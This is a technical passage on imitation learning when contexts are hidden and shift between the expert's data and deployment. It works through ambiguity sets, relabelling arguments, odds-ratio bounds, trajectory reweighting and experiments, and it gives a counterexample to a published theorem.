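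Exact coincidences are rare, but near ones are not. If the two contexts in the example have probabilities 0.51 and 0.49, the learner needs about 2,500 episodes before the gap between the shares under the expert's policy and its reversal reaches twice the standard error. With 20 contexts there are about a million deterministic policies, whose shares all lie between 0 and 1, so neighbouring shares are on average about a millionth apart. Distinguishing such close shares could take around a trillion episodes, and the learner would also have to know the context probabilities to about a millionth.

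Allowing stochastic policies turns the coincidence into a shortage of equations. Let p₁ and p₂ be the probabilities of taking b in x1 and x2. The data give one equation,

ρ(x1) p₁ + ρ(x2) p₂ = observed share of b,

for two unknowns. Statisticians call this problem ecological inference: estimating how groups behave from averages over a mixed population. Kuriwaki and McCartan (2026), in *The Role of Confounders and Linearity in Ecological Inference*, use the example of voters, where each county reports its overall vote and its racial composition but not how each group voted.

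Duncan and Davis proposed in 1953 to report every value that the equation allows. *Monotone Ecological Inference* (Elzayn, Goldin and colleagues, 2025) gives the formula for this method of bounds. When x1 has probability 0.9 and the expert takes b in 90% of episodes, the data nearly determine what the expert does in the common context (p₁ must lie between 8/9 and 1) but don't constrain what it does in the rare one (p₂ can be anything from 0 to 1).

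Whether to consider stochastic policies depends on the kind of expert. An exactly optimal expert randomises only between equally good actions, so the stochastic policy in the table can be optimal only if B and C are tied in x1. Almost any small change to the reward would break that tie, so considering only deterministic policies is a fairly mild restriction for this kind of expert.

It is wrong for an entropy-regularised expert, because such an expert always randomises. Suppose x1 still has probability 0.9 and the expert takes b in 80% of episodes. The expert might take b with probability 0.80 in both contexts, or 0.85 in x1 and 0.35 in x2. By Cao and colleagues' Theorem 1, applied to each context separately, each of these policies is optimal for some reward. So the learner can't tell which action the expert prefers in x2, or even whether the context affects the choice. This ambiguity doesn't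 require special context frequencies.

### The ambiguity set

Tennenholtz and colleagues restrict attention to deterministic policies. The ambiguity set of the expert's policy π_e is

Υ(π_e) = { deterministic π : d^π_{ρ_o}(s,a) = d^{π_e}_{ρ_e}(s,a) for all s and a },

where the superscript on the marginal occupancy shows which policy produces it. With equally likely contexts, the set in the example contains the expert's policy and its reversal.

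Their Theorem 1 shows that when ρ_e = ρ_o, every policy π₀ in Υ(π_e) has the same ambiguity set as π_e, and that if π₀ differs from π_e, some reward makes π₀ optimal and π_e suboptimal. A learner who has only the marginal occupancy therefore can't rule out any policy in Υ(π_e).

The first half follows from the definition. Since π₀ and π_e have the same marginal occupancy, any policy that matches one also matches the other. For the second half, choose the reward

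r₀(s,a,x) = 1 if a = π₀(s,x), and 0 otherwise.

Following π₀ earns 1 at every step, so π₀ has value 1, and no policy can do better. A policy that sometimes departs from π₀ in a state it reaches earns less than 1, so it is not optimal.

This last step works only if the two policies differ at a state that π_e reaches. In the example, the expert never reaches C in x1 or B in x2, so it could take either action there without changing the data. Counting every combination gives four versions of the expert's policy and four of its reversal, eight policies in all. Two versions of the same policy behave identically and have the same value under every reward, so no r₀ can make one optimal and the other not. The theorem as printed does not exclude this case, but it holds if policies that take the same actions at every state they reach count as one.

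The theorem also doesn't imply that the set is large. If action b led to a different state in each context, say to one ward for x1 patients and to another for x2 patients, we could recover p₁ and p₂ separately from the time spent in each ward. The reversal remains possible in the example because B and C look the same in both contexts.

The set may also not contain an optimal policy, because all its members are deterministic while Theorem 1 allows the expert's policy to be stochastic. Suppose x1 has probability 0.9, B and C are equally good in x1, and B is better in x2. The stochastic policy from the table is then optimal, and an expert might follow it. The only deterministic policy with the same marginal occupancy takes b in x1 and c in x2, which is wrong for every x2 patient. If the expert instead took b in half of all episodes, no deterministic policy would match the marginal occupancy,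 and the set would be empty.

### Information that shrinks the set

The proof relies on being able to choose any reward. For example, r₀ could give a high reward for treating patients who already have high blood pressure with a drug that raises it. A learner who can exclude such rewards may be left with fewer candidates. In the three-state example, knowing that B is better than C in x1 is enough, because the reversal is then no longer optimal. Knowing that the reward does not depend on the context is a much stronger restriction.

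Even rough knowledge of the expert's behaviour can narrow the set of possible policies. If the two contexts are equally likely and the expert takes b in half of the episodes, the method of bounds allows any p₁ from 0 to 1. If the learner also knows that the expert takes b at least as often in x1 as in x2, then p₁ must be at least 0.5 and p₂ at most 0.5, which excludes the reversal. Elzayn and colleagues used an assumption of this type to estimate the difference in Covid-19 vaccination rates between Democrats and Republicans from county data. They assumed that party differences within counties ran in the same direction as differences between counties. The resulting range of possible differences was about 67% narrower than the range from the method of bounds, and it excluded zero.

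Data from several places can supply the missing equations. Suppose one hospital has equal numbers of x1 and x2 patients and its doctors take action b half the time, while another has 90% x1 patients and its doctors take b 90% of the time. If doctors at both hospitals follow the same policy, then p₁ + p₂ = 1 and 0.9p₁ + 0.1p₂ = 0.9. The only solution is p₁ = 1 and p₂ = 0, even if stochastic policies are allowed. In longer problems, the same method recovers the occupancy in each context if the number of linearly independent context distributions equals the number of contexts.

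However, the assumption of a shared policy can fail badly. Kuriwaki and McCartan describe the vote for the segregationist George Wallace in the 1968 US presidential election. A survey found that only 0.3% of Black respondents who voted in the former Confederate states had chosen him. Yet in North Carolina, Wallace did best in counties with larger Black populations, because white voters there supported him more than white voters elsewhere did. The county results alone would wrongly suggest that Black voters favoured him. Doctors might similarly treat the same kind of patient differently in hospitals where such patients are common, and the two equations would then give a wrong answer.

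### Averaging over the candidates

If several candidates remain, the learner still has to act. Tennenholtz and colleagues propose the averaged policy

π̄(a|s,x) = Σ_{π∈Υ} d^π(s,a|x) / Σ_{π∈Υ} Σ_a' d^π(s,a'|x).

Let α be the fraction of the ambiguity set that is optimal under the true reward, and v* the optimal value. Their Proposition 1 states that

v(π̄) ≥ α v* + (1 − α) min_{π∈Υ} v(π).

To prove this, we average the occupancies of all the candidates in each context. The result is the occupancy of a policy, and dividing it by its total for each state gives that policy, π̄. Since value is linear in occupancy, the value of π̄ is the average value of the candidates. A fraction α of them have value v*, and the rest have at least the minimum value.

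The formula weights each candidate's action probabilities by how often that candidate reaches the state. Suppose one candidate goes to a clinic and takes action b there, while another never goes to the clinic but would take c if it did. The averaged policy always takes b at the clinic because only the first candidate gets there, whereas a simple average of the action probabilities would take each action half of the time. An easy way to achieve the same value is to pick a candidate at random at the start of each episode and follow it to the end.

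In the three-state example with equally likely contexts, π̄ chooses uniformly at random at A. Half of the set is optimal, the optimal value is 0.5 and the worst value is 0, so the bound is 0.25, which equals the value of π̄. No policy can guarantee more, because any policy's values under r and under the reward that swaps the contexts sum to at most 0.5, so at least one of them is at most 0.25. But a learner who always went to B would also get 0.25 under both rewards, without looking at the expert data.

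The bound can be far below the actual value. Suppose there are 20 equally likely contexts, with B the right action in ten of them and C in the other ten. The set then contains 184,756 policies, one for each way of choosing ten contexts out of 20. Only one is optimal and the worst has value 0, so the bound is almost zero. But the averaged policy takes the right action half the time and has value 0.25. The learner also can't calculate the bound, since both α and the minimum depend on the unknown reward.

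Averaging is also not always the best response to ambiguity. Suppose B is right in 18 of the 20 contexts. There are now 190 candidates, and π̄ takes b with probability 0.9 in every context. It is right with probability 0.9 · 0.9 + 0.1 · 0.1 = 0.82 and has value 0.41. Always taking b is right in 90% of episodes and has value 0.45. If the amount at stake varied between contexts but never exceeded 1 per step, always taking b could lose at most 0.05 compared with the optimum, while π̄ could lose up to 0.09. Always taking b is not in the ambiguity set, so the expert can't have done it. But matching how often the expert took c has little benefit when the learner doesn't know in which contexts to take it.

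### Finding the candidates

To calculate π̄, the learner needs the ambiguity set. The algorithm that Tennenholtz and colleagues give finds its members one at a time. In each round it looks for the deterministic policy with the lowest score, where

score = mismatch − c · novelty.

Mismatch is the total variation distance (half the sum of absolute differences) between the policy's marginal occupancy and the expert's. Novelty is the total variation distance between the policy's occupancy and that of the nearest policy already found, with the contexts kept separate. The weight c is small and positive.

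Suppose the contexts are equally likely and the first round finds the expert's policy, which has no mismatch. In the second round, the reversal also has no mismatch, and its novelty is 1 because it acts differently in every context, so its score is −c. Always taking b has a mismatch of 0.5 and a novelty of 0.5, so it scores higher and the algorithm picks the reversal. In the third round, these two policies score 0 and every other policy scores more, as long as c is below 1. The algorithm therefore picks one of the two again, stops and returns the average.

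The weight must be small enough that novelty never makes up for a mismatch. If x1 has probability 0.9, the reversal has a mismatch of 0.8 and a novelty of 1, so a weight above 0.8 would wrongly admit it. Proposition 3 in the paper guarantees that if the set is finite, some range of small weights works, and with those weights the number of rounds equals the size of the set. But the upper end of that range depends on how closely the wrong policies match the data, which the learner may not know. Copies that differ only at unvisited states have no novelty, so the algorithm doesn't list them separately. Otherwise, policies that reach fewer states would get extra weight in the average because they have more copies.

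The guarantee assumes that the algorithm finds the lowest score in every round, which can be very hard. Even for a single choice between two actions, matching the expert with a deterministic policy requires finding a set of contexts whose probabilities add up to the observed share. This is the subset sum problem, which is NP-complete, so no known method solves every large case quickly. *Bad-Policy Density* (2021) uses a similar correspondence between deterministic policies and subsets to prove that another problem about the values of such policies is NP-hard. A matching stochastic policy is much easier to find, because the conditions on its occupancies are linear and linear programming can solve them.

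In practice, Tennenholtz and colleagues search by gradient descent with neural networks, which may miss some candidates. They tested the algorithm on a simulated recommender system with 100 expert trajectories, where the hidden context consisted of 20 features of each user. When the users had the same distribution in the data and at deployment, the learner reached the optimal score. The features had different distributions from one another, which may have prevented the kind of symmetry that allows the reversal in the three-state example.

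## A shift in hidden contexts when the reward depends on them

In the three-state example, the learner could rule out the reversal when x1 had probability 0.9 and a deterministic expert went to B in 90% of episodes, but only because it knew ρ_e, the context distribution behind the expert data. If the learner doesn't know ρ_e, the same records also fit an expert who follows the reversal and met x1 in only 10% of episodes. In both cases, (A,b) and (B,b) each have an occupancy of 0.45, and (A,c) and (C,c) each have an occupancy of 0.05.

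The learner still knows ρ_o, because it sees the contexts at deployment. But it can't infer anything about ρ_e from ρ_o unless something limits the difference between them. A hospital that starts measuring blood pressure soon learns how it is distributed among its own patients, but it may not know how it was distributed among the patients in another hospital's old records.

### Contexts missing from the expert data

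If a context occurs at deployment but not in the expert data, the data don't constrain what the expert would do in it, whether or not contexts are recorded. Tennenholtz and colleagues therefore assume a support condition, which requires every context with positive probability under ρ_o to have positive probability under ρ_e.

A context satisfies the condition however rarely it occurs in the expert's episodes, because identifiability assumes unlimited data. But if a context occurs in one in a thousand episodes, a dataset of 100 episodes would not include it about 90% of the time. The learner also can't check the condition using records that omit the context. It needs another source to establish, for example, that the expert's hospital treated children.

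The support condition is sometimes enough to identify the policy under any shift. If the expert took b in every episode, then the expert chose b in every context that occurred, however common each one was. Under the support condition, these contexts include all those at deployment, so the expert would choose b there too. If the expert's choices varied, the support condition may not be enough.

### Turning one expert into another

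Tennenholtz and colleagues show in their Theorem 2 that if the dynamics do not depend on the context and there are at least as many contexts as actions, there are two policies that can produce the same marginal occupancy, each under its own context distribution. There are also two rewards such that each policy is optimal for its own reward and catastrophic for the other policy's.

The proof relabels the contexts. Let τ be a permutation of them, and start from an expert with policy π_1 who meets contexts with distribution ρ_1. Define a second expert by

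π_2(a|s,x) = π_1(a|s,τ(x)) and ρ_2(x) = ρ_1(τ(x)).

The second expert acts in context x as the first expert acts in context τ(x), and encounters x as often as the first encounters τ(x). The table shows an example with three contexts and three treatments.

| Context | First expert: share of patients | First expert: treatment | Second expert: share of patients | Second expert: treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
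| x1 | 0.6 | a1 | 0.3 | a2 |
| x2 | 0.3 | a2 | 0.1 | a3 |
| x3 | 0.1 | a3 | 0.6 | a1 |

Both experts give a1 to 60% of their patients, a2 to 30% and a3 to 10%. In general, when there is a single state, the second expert takes action a with frequency

Σ_x ρ_2(x) π_2(a|x) = Σ_x ρ_1(τ(x)) π_1(a|τ(x)) = Σ_x ρ_1(x) π_1(a|x).

The last step holds because τ(x) runs through every context exactly once.

Let r_1 be 1 when the action is the one π_1 takes in that context and 0 otherwise, and define r_2 in the same way from π_2. Under r_1, π_1 gets a reward of 1 at every step, while π_2 always gets 0 because it takes a different action from π_1 in every context. Under r_2, these rewards are swapped. This holds for any ρ_o, so knowing the deployment distribution doesn't help. If the permutation leaves some contexts unchanged, we can set both rewards to 0 in those contexts, which makes all policies equally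 good there.

The printed proof uses the same idea for a single state, but it gives some contexts probability zero in the expert data, which can break the support condition. Starting from a ρ_1 that is positive everywhere avoids this, because ρ_2 only rearranges the same probabilities. The theorem also assumes more contexts than necessary, since swapping two contexts in which the expert acts differently is enough, even if there are ten actions. With at least as many contexts as actions, a deterministic expert can use every action, so the construction can reproduce any action frequencies.

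The argument extends to many states if the distribution of starting states, ν(s|x), is also the same in every context. An episode in context x under π_2 then has the same starting distribution, action probabilities and transitions as an episode in τ(x) under π_1. So d^{π_2}(s,a|x) = d^{π_1}(s,a|τ(x)), and averaging over contexts gives the same marginal occupancy for both experts. The two rewards still work if π_1 and π_2 differ in every state, for example when each policy uses one action throughout an episode.

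Theorem 2 as printed doesn't mention starting states, but they affect what the learner can infer. If x1 patients always arrive by ambulance and x2 patients always walk in, the records show directly what the expert does in each context. A weaker correlation between context and starting state can also help. Suppose 80% of x1 patients and 30% of x2 patients arrive by ambulance, and the learner can measure these rates at deployment. If 75% of the expert's patients arrived by ambulance, then 0.8ρ_e(x1) + 0.3(1 − ρ_e(x1)) = 0.75, which gives ρ_e(x1) = 0.9. The learner then knows the context distribution behind the data and, if the expert is deterministic, can again exclude the reversal.

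Relabelling also works for an entropy-regularised expert. If π_1 is optimal for r(s,a,x), then π_2 is optimal for r(s,a,τ(x)), because the dynamics are the same in every context. So although action frequencies reveal differences in reward when the context is known, they do not show which context those differences belong to when it is hidden. The wrong policy takes every action some of the time, so it is not strictly catastrophic here, but it still gives the wrong actions higher probability.

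Expert data can help with imitation even when the dynamics are context-free and nothing more is known about ρ_e or the reward, as the expert who always takes b shows. Tennenholtz and colleagues' conclusion that the data are useless in this setting is therefore too strong in general. It does hold for the three-state example once both B and C appear in the records, because no learner can then guarantee a value above 0.25, which tossing a coin at A achieves without any data.

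### Noisy records of the context

A crude measurement of the context can be enough to distinguish an expert from its relabelled version. Suppose the records include a rough blood-pressure reading that shows "low" for 80% of x1 patients and 30% of x2 patients, while the expert used a more accurate instrument. If 80% of the patients who received b have a low reading, they must be x1 patients. In the relabelled version, b would go to x2 patients, and only 30% of them would have a low reading.

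This calculation requires the reading to have the same error rates in both hospitals. *Causal Imitation Learning Under Measurement Error and Distribution Shift* (Bo and Ghassami, 2026) studies the case where these rates differ. In its model, a hidden part of the state changes over time, and the learner sees only noisy measurements of it. Behaviour cloning from those measurements can remain biased however much data there is, because it relies on a relation between measurements and actions that no longer holds.

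Bo and Ghassami propose a different target for the learner, which is the action the expert would choose most often in each state if someone set the state from outside and the hidden variable varied as it does in the population. They give conditions under which the demonstrations identify this action. The target depends on the mix of patients but not on the instrument. At state A, it is b when 90% of patients have context x1, and c when only 10% do. The method therefore protects against a shift in the measurements, but not fully against a shift from ρ_e to ρ_o. Its target also ignores the context, which the learner in Theorem 2 can see.

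### Limiting the size of the shift

The relabelled expert may need a very different patient population, which the learner may have reason to doubt. Tennenholtz and colleagues express such doubts with a bound Γ ≥ 1 on the odds ratio of each context:

1/Γ ≤ [ρ_o(x)(1 − ρ_e(x))] / [ρ_e(x)(1 − ρ_o(x))] ≤ Γ.

With Γ = 1 there is no shift. With Γ = 2, a context that makes up half of the episodes at deployment made up between a third and two thirds of the expert's. We apply the bound to every context that occurs in either distribution, so it implies the support condition. (The paper states the support assumption the other way round, but its proof needs this direction.)

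Their Theorem 5 enlarges the ambiguity set to include every deterministic policy whose marginal occupancy at deployment differs from that in the expert data by at most Γ − 1 for each state-action pair. It states that a deterministic expert's policy always belongs to this larger set. To prove it, we rearrange the upper bound to get ρ_o(x)/ρ_e(x) ≤ Γ, so ρ_o(x) − ρ_e(x) ≤ (Γ − 1)ρ_e(x). Multiplying by d(s,a|x), which is at most 1, and summing over contexts shows that the deployment occupancy exceeds that in the data by at most Γ − 1. The lower bound limits the difference in the other direction.

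The theorem guarantees that the set contains the right policy, but the set may also contain many wrong ones. Once Γ reaches 2, the tolerance is 1, and two occupancies can never differ by more than 1, so the set contains every deterministic policy. Exchanging ρ_e and ρ_o in the proof improves the tolerance to 1 − 1/Γ, which stays below 1 but can still admit many policies.

The three-state example shows how much information this test discards. Let ρ_o(x1) = 0.9, and suppose the expert went to B in 90% of episodes. At deployment, the reversal would go to B in 10%, so its occupancy of (A,b) would be 0.05 instead of 0.45. The difference is 0.40, so the reversal enters the set once Γ reaches 1.4. But the reversal can produce the expert data only if ρ_e(x1) = 0.1. The odds of x1 are 9 at deployment and would have been 1/9 in the expert data, so the odds ratio is 81. Direct reasoning therefore excludes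 the reversal for any Γ below 81.

The difference arises because Theorem 5 compares each policy's occupancy at deployment with the expert data, whereas the direct method checks whether any permitted ρ_e would make the policy reproduce the data exactly. This check is a linear programme for each candidate policy, because the data give linear equations in the unknown probabilities ρ_e(x) and the odds-ratio bound confines each probability to an interval. With many contexts, there may be too many candidates to check one by one.

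How much the bound helps depends on the data. The table gives the odds ratio required under each policy to explain different shares of episodes going to B, still with ρ_o(x1) = 0.9.

| Share of episodes going to B | Needed by the policy that takes b in x1 | Needed by its reversal |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 | 81 |
| 70% | 3.9 | 21 |
| 50% | 9 | 9 |
| 30% | 21 | 3.9 |

In the third row, no bound can separate the two policies. In the last row, if the expert takes b in x1 and the shift has an odds ratio of 21, a learner who wrongly assumes Γ = 10 excludes the right policy and confidently adopts the catastrophic one. If the two contexts are equally likely at deployment, both policies always require the same odds ratio, so a bound doesn't help.

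Tennenholtz and colleagues suggest applying Theorem 5 in practice by running the algorithm that finds the ambiguity set and adding random noise of up to Γ − 1 to the expert's occupancies in each round. The learner would stop after a fixed number of rounds and choose a robust policy from those found. They give no guarantee for this version.

### Matching the data while the score collapses

Tennenholtz and colleagues also ran their recommender experiment with a shift. The simulator was RecSim's Interest Evolution environment. According to *Batch-Constrained Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Session-based Recommendation* (2020), users in this environment click on a recommended item or skip it, and clicking on items from a category they already like tends to increase their interest in that category. By default there are 20 categories.

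The learner again had 100 expert trajectories, and each recommendation offered 10 items. The averages of the 20 hidden features among the expert's users rose steadily from 0.27 for the first feature to 0.71 for the last. The shift strength ranged from 0, where the learner's users had the same feature distributions as the expert's, to 1, where the order of those distributions was reversed across the features. At a strength of 0.5, every feature had an average of 0.59 among the learner's users.

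The learner's score was optimal without a shift but fell as the shift grew, and at a shift strength of 1 the learner ended up with a catastrophic policy. The learner measured its success by how well its behaviour matched the expert data, and it still seemed to be doing well on that measure, so an engineer monitoring nothing else would have had no warning.

The three-state example shows why matching works at one end of the range and fails at the other. Suppose the expert went to B in 90% of episodes because 90% of its contexts were x1. Consider every policy, deterministic or stochastic, that also goes to B in 90% of episodes at deployment.

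| Share of x1 at deployment | Value of policies that match the data | Best possible value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.40 to 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 to 0.30 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.00 to 0.10 | 0.50 |

When there is no shift, a learner that matches the data must take the right action in most episodes. In the simulator, a learner that confused the first feature with the last would probably have recommended the wrong kinds of item far too often, and the mismatch with the data would have been visible. The optimal score at zero shift therefore doesn't show that the data identified the expert's policy in rare contexts.

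With a shift, the right policy no longer matches the data. When the frequency of x1 falls to 10%, the right policy goes to B in only 10% of episodes, so a learner that matches the data by going to B in 90% of episodes must be wrong in most of them. Choosing a better policy among those that match the data can't fix this, because the best of them has a value of only 0.10.

The experiment was a deliberate worst case. Reversing the order of the distributions is the kind of relabelling that Theorem 2 uses, and Tennenholtz and colleagues say that their user distributions may not be realistic. The theorem may not strictly apply to the simulator, because users' interests affect their clicks and so possibly the dynamics. The collapse suggests that this effect didn't give the learner enough information about the contexts to avoid the problem.

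### Adding an observed reward

A learner that sees its reward at deployment can learn the right action in each context by trial and error, without the expert data. The data are therefore worth using only if they speed up learning without misleading the learner.

One approach is to add a penalty for departing from the data:

maximise v(π) − η D( d^π_{ρ_o}, d^{π_e}_{ρ_e} ),

where D measures the mismatch between the two marginal occupancies and η > 0 sets its weight. Without a shift this is safe, because the expert's policy has the highest value and no mismatch. With a shift it can fail even though the learner sees the reward. Suppose x1 made up 90% of the expert's contexts but makes up only 10% at deployment, and let D be the total variation distance. The right policy then has value 0.5 and mismatch 0.8. If η is above 0.5, a policy that matches the data and has value 0.1 gets a higher score.

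Tennenholtz and colleagues therefore fit the context distribution as well:

maximise v(π) − η min_ρ D( d^π_{ρ_o}, d^{π_e}_ρ ).

The penalty is now the smallest mismatch between the expert's behaviour and the learner's over all choices of the context distribution ρ. For the expert's policy, setting ρ = ρ_o removes the mismatch, so its score is the optimal value v*. Because the penalty is never negative, no policy can score more than v*, and any policy that scores v* must have value v*. Every solution is therefore optimal under any shift that satisfies the support condition.

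This safety limits what the learner can infer from the demonstrations. In the three-state example, changing ρ can produce any mix of episodes going to B and to C. Every policy that repeats b in B and c in C, including the reversal, can therefore avoid the penalty, so the learner has to find out what to do at A from the rewards alone. The learner can still use the data to identify actions that are bad in every context. If a third action led from A to a dead end and the expert never took it, no choice of ρ would produce episodes that end there. The penalty would then discourage the learner from going there even before it had seen any reward.

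### Corrective trajectory sampling

The learner can't reweight the contexts directly because the records omit them. But each episode has only one context, so the learner can reweight whole episodes instead, which Tennenholtz and colleagues call corrective trajectory sampling. They show (Proposition 2) that if the support condition holds, suitable weights on the expert's episodes reproduce the occupancy under the best-fitting ρ as the number of episodes grows. The proof weights each episode by ρ(x)/ρ_e(x), where x is its hidden context, and applies the law of large numbers. The learner doesn't know these weights, so it has to search for weights that minimise the mismatch.

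Suppose 90 of 100 expert episodes go to B and 10 go to C, while the right policy at deployment goes to B only 10% of the time. Weighting each B episode by 1/900 and each C episode by 9/100 reproduces the right mix. The ten C episodes then carry 90% of the weight, so the reweighted data are only about as reliable as 12 equally weighted episodes.

Reweighting episodes can do more than change the context distribution. If a drug works half the time in every patient, the weights could be larger for episodes in which it happened to work, making the drug look more effective than it would in any mix of patients. The method is still safe, since the expert's policy has no penalty and every other policy's penalty is at least zero. But the penalty is weaker, so the data guide the learner less.

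The paper describes the search as drawing many weight vectors at random and keeping the best one, which would work badly under a large shift. If the weights in the example above were uniformly random, the total weight on the B episodes would average 0.90 across draws, with a standard deviation of about 0.03, so a draw close to the required 0.10 would practically never occur. The paper's appendix reports using an optimisation package with a budget of 10,000, which may have searched more effectively.

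### What the convergence theorem guarantees

The penalty isn't a sum of fixed amounts per step, so the learner can't subtract it from the reward and run a standard algorithm. In *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs*, Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues (2021) give a method that works for any convex function of the occupancy, using a game between two algorithms. A "cost player" uses the behaviour so far to set a per-step penalty for each state-action pair, and a "policy player" solves the ordinary reinforcement learning problem with those penalties. The average of the resulting policies approaches a solution, although there may be no single fixed reward that leads to it. The learner can act on this average by drawing one of the policies for each episode, as with π̄.

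Tennenholtz and colleagues add a step at the start of each round that fits the expert's context distribution to the learner's current behaviour. They prove in Theorem 4 that the method comes within ε of the best score after on the order of 1/ε⁴ samples, provided the policy player solves round k to within 1/√k of the optimum. To prove this, they show that the penalty remains convex after minimising over ρ and then apply a lemma by Zahavy and colleagues.

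The exponent in the 1/ε⁴ sample count comes from two sources. The average error after K rounds is of order 1/√K, so the method needs about 1/ε² rounds. Solving round k to within 1/√k takes a number of samples proportional to k, so the total over K rounds is proportional to K², or 1/ε⁴. The lemma also assumes bounded charges, but the version in Theorem 4 measures mismatch by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, whose charges can grow without limit where the learner visits state-action pairs that are very rare in the expert data.

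Theorem 4 proves convergence but does not show that the data speed up learning, as Tennenholtz and colleagues acknowledge. The known guarantees without expert data are better. Zahavy and colleagues cite an algorithm that solves an ordinary discounted problem to within ε with on the order of 1/ε² samples. These guarantees are upper bounds, so they don't prove that the expert data slow learning, but any case for using the data has to rest on experiments or other theory.

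### The assistive-care experiments

The main experiments used Assistive Gym, a simulator in which a robot helps disabled people with four tasks: feeding, dressing, bathing and drinking. The context described the patient's sex, body size, impairment and preferences for how the robot touched them. Tennenholtz and colleagues drew some of the expert's patients from the simulator's default population and the rest from shifted populations. The shifted populations supplied 30% of patients in the mild condition and 80% in the severe one. In one shifted population, 70% of patients had a tremor instead of 20%, and 80% were men instead of 30%.

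The expert trained with a detailed reward that included the distance to the goal, such as the distance from the spoon to the mouth. The learner's reward left out this distance, which made the task much harder to learn from scratch. Each result was an average over five runs.

In all four tasks, the algorithm learned better policies with expert data than without, whether or not it used corrective trajectory sampling. The size of the shift strongly affected performance in feeding, drinking and dressing, and the correction improved results in some cases. In the recommender system, combining the reward with the corrected data also improved learning under a strong shift, where pure imitation had failed completely.

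Even uncorrected data helped, and one reason is probably that much of what the expert did, such as bringing a spoon to the patient's mouth, is right for every patient. A learner that rarely receives a reward benefits from seeing these actions, even if the details suit a different population. The shift was also milder than in the recommender system. Even in the severe condition, a fifth of the expert's patients came from the default population, so no deployment context was more than five times rarer in the expert data than at deployment.

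Unlike the algorithm in Theorem 4, the implementation used neural networks, a different measure of mismatch, and an adaptive weight on the data during training. The experiments are therefore evidence that expert data can help when rewards are sparse, but they don't test the theorem's rate of convergence.

### Where theory does show faster learning

Tennenholtz, Shalit and colleagues (2020) prove a speed-up for simpler problems in *Bandits with Partially Observable Confounded Data*. They consider single decisions in which each action's expected reward is a weighted sum of d features. The logged data contain only L of these features, but the learner sees all of them online. Suppose the expected reward of a drug is w₁ times age plus w₂ times severity, and the logs omit severity. If severity rises by 0.5 on average with each unit of age among the patients who received the drug, the slope in a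 regression of reward on age converges to w₁ + 0.5w₂. This gives the learner one equation relating the two weights, which leaves less to learn online even though it identifies neither weight.

If the learner knows these equations exactly, the bound on its regret after T decisions among K actions falls from order d√(KT) to (d − L)√(KT), ignoring logarithms. The 0.5 depends on how the clinicians chose their patients, so the learner has to estimate it by asking the clinicians what they would do for new patients. This estimation adds a factor to the bound. The method also requires logged rewards, which expert demonstrations usually lack.

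In *Sequential Decision Making with Expert Demonstrations under Unobserved Heterogeneity*, Balazadeh, Chidambaram and colleagues (2024) use demonstrations that do not include rewards. Their learner faces one unobserved context for many episodes. It first uses the expert data to estimate how likely each kind of problem is, then learns from its own rewards. In simulations with ten actions and 1,000 demonstrations, its average regret over 1,500 episodes was 0.7 when the experts mostly chose the same action and 24.5 when their choices varied most. Balazadeh and colleagues also prove a regret bound for a related algorithm with optimal experts. The bound shrinks to zero as the experts' choices become the same across contexts.

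Both papers assume that contexts have the same distribution in the recorded data and online. If the distribution shifts in an unknown way, a learner using either method could start from wrong equations or wrong expectations about which problems are common. Neither proof covers how long the learner would take to recover.

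## A shift in hidden contexts when the reward does not depend on them

The relabelled experts of Theorem 2 need a reward that changes with the context, but many objectives are the same in every context. A hospital may value recovery equally in every patient, even though a drug cures only some of them. The reward is then context-free, r(s,a), and the hidden context affects only the dynamics P(s'|s,a,x) and perhaps the starting state.

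Tennenholtz and colleagues conclude that imitation is easy in this case, but Theorem 3 in their October 2021 preprint, which gives this result, is false as stated. The theorem is that, under the support condition and with a context-free reward, every policy in the ambiguity set is optimal at deployment, however much the contexts have shifted. The ambiguity set consists of every deterministic policy that matches the expert data at deployment. In the abstract of the 2022 conference version, they still claim "possibility and impossibility results" for arbitrary shifts.

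### The proof, line by line

Let π_0 be a policy in the ambiguity set. Its value at deployment is

v(π_0) = Σ_x ρ_o(x) Σ_{s,a} d^{π_0}(s,a|x) r(s,a).

Because r does not depend on x, we can average the occupancies over contexts before multiplying by the reward:

v(π_0) = Σ_{s,a} d^{π_0}_{ρ_o}(s,a) r(s,a).

The policy matches the expert data, so we can substitute the expert's marginal occupancy:

v(π_0) = Σ_{s,a} d^{π_e}_{ρ_e}(s,a) r(s,a).

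The right-hand side is the expert's average value over its own mix of contexts. The expert is optimal, so

v(π_0) = max_π Σ_x ρ_e(x) Σ_{s,a} d^π(s,a|x) r(s,a).

The proof is correct up to here. It then concludes that π_0 is itself a best policy for the expert's mix of contexts, and applies a lemma that, under the support condition, any best policy for ρ_e is also a best policy for ρ_o. The lemma is sound because a policy may act differently in each context. If it were suboptimal in some context with positive probability, changing it in that context alone would raise the average. A best policy for ρ_e is therefore optimal in every context that occurs at deployment.

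The mistake is in the conclusion the proof draws from the lemma. The proof calculates the value of π_0 when contexts follow ρ_o, but the conclusion is about the value of π_0 when contexts follow ρ_e, which the proof never calculates.

### A matching policy that is not optimal

We can turn the three-state example into a counterexample. Each step in B now gives a reward of 1 in every context, and each step in C gives 0. In contexts x1 and x1′, the agent can go to either B or C. In x2, both actions lead to C, and the expert picks action c.

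| Context | Share in expert data | Share at deployment | Expert goes to | Matching policy goes to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 0.25 | 0.5 | B | B |
| x1′ | 0.25 | 0.3 | B | C |
| x2 | 0.5 | 0.2 | C | C |

The expert goes to B in half of its episodes, and so does the matching policy at deployment. With γ = 0.5, the pairs (A,b), (A,c), (B,b) and (C,c) each have a marginal occupancy of 0.25 in both cases. The matching policy earns 0.5γ = 0.25, while the best policy, which also goes to B in x1′, earns 0.8γ = 0.40.

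If B means recovery, x2 patients are those neither treatment can help. Half of the patients at the old hospital recovered, so the learner leaves the x1′ patients uncured to reproduce that rate. The proof does not account for the resulting gap in reward in the expert's mix of contexts, where the learner's policy would earn only 0.125 and the expert's 0.25.

No other deterministic policy matches the data, except those that differ only in states they never visit. The best policy goes to B in 80% of episodes, so it is not in the ambiguity set, and averaging over the set therefore doesn't help. Allowing stochastic policies doesn't help either, because every policy that matches the data goes to B half the time and earns 0.25.

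### What remains true

Let w(x) be the highest value that any policy can achieve in context x, and let W(ρ) = Σ_x ρ(x) w(x) be its average. The correct part of the proof shows that every matching policy has value W(ρ_e) at deployment. The optimum there is W(ρ_o), so the loss from matching is

W(ρ_o) − W(ρ_e).

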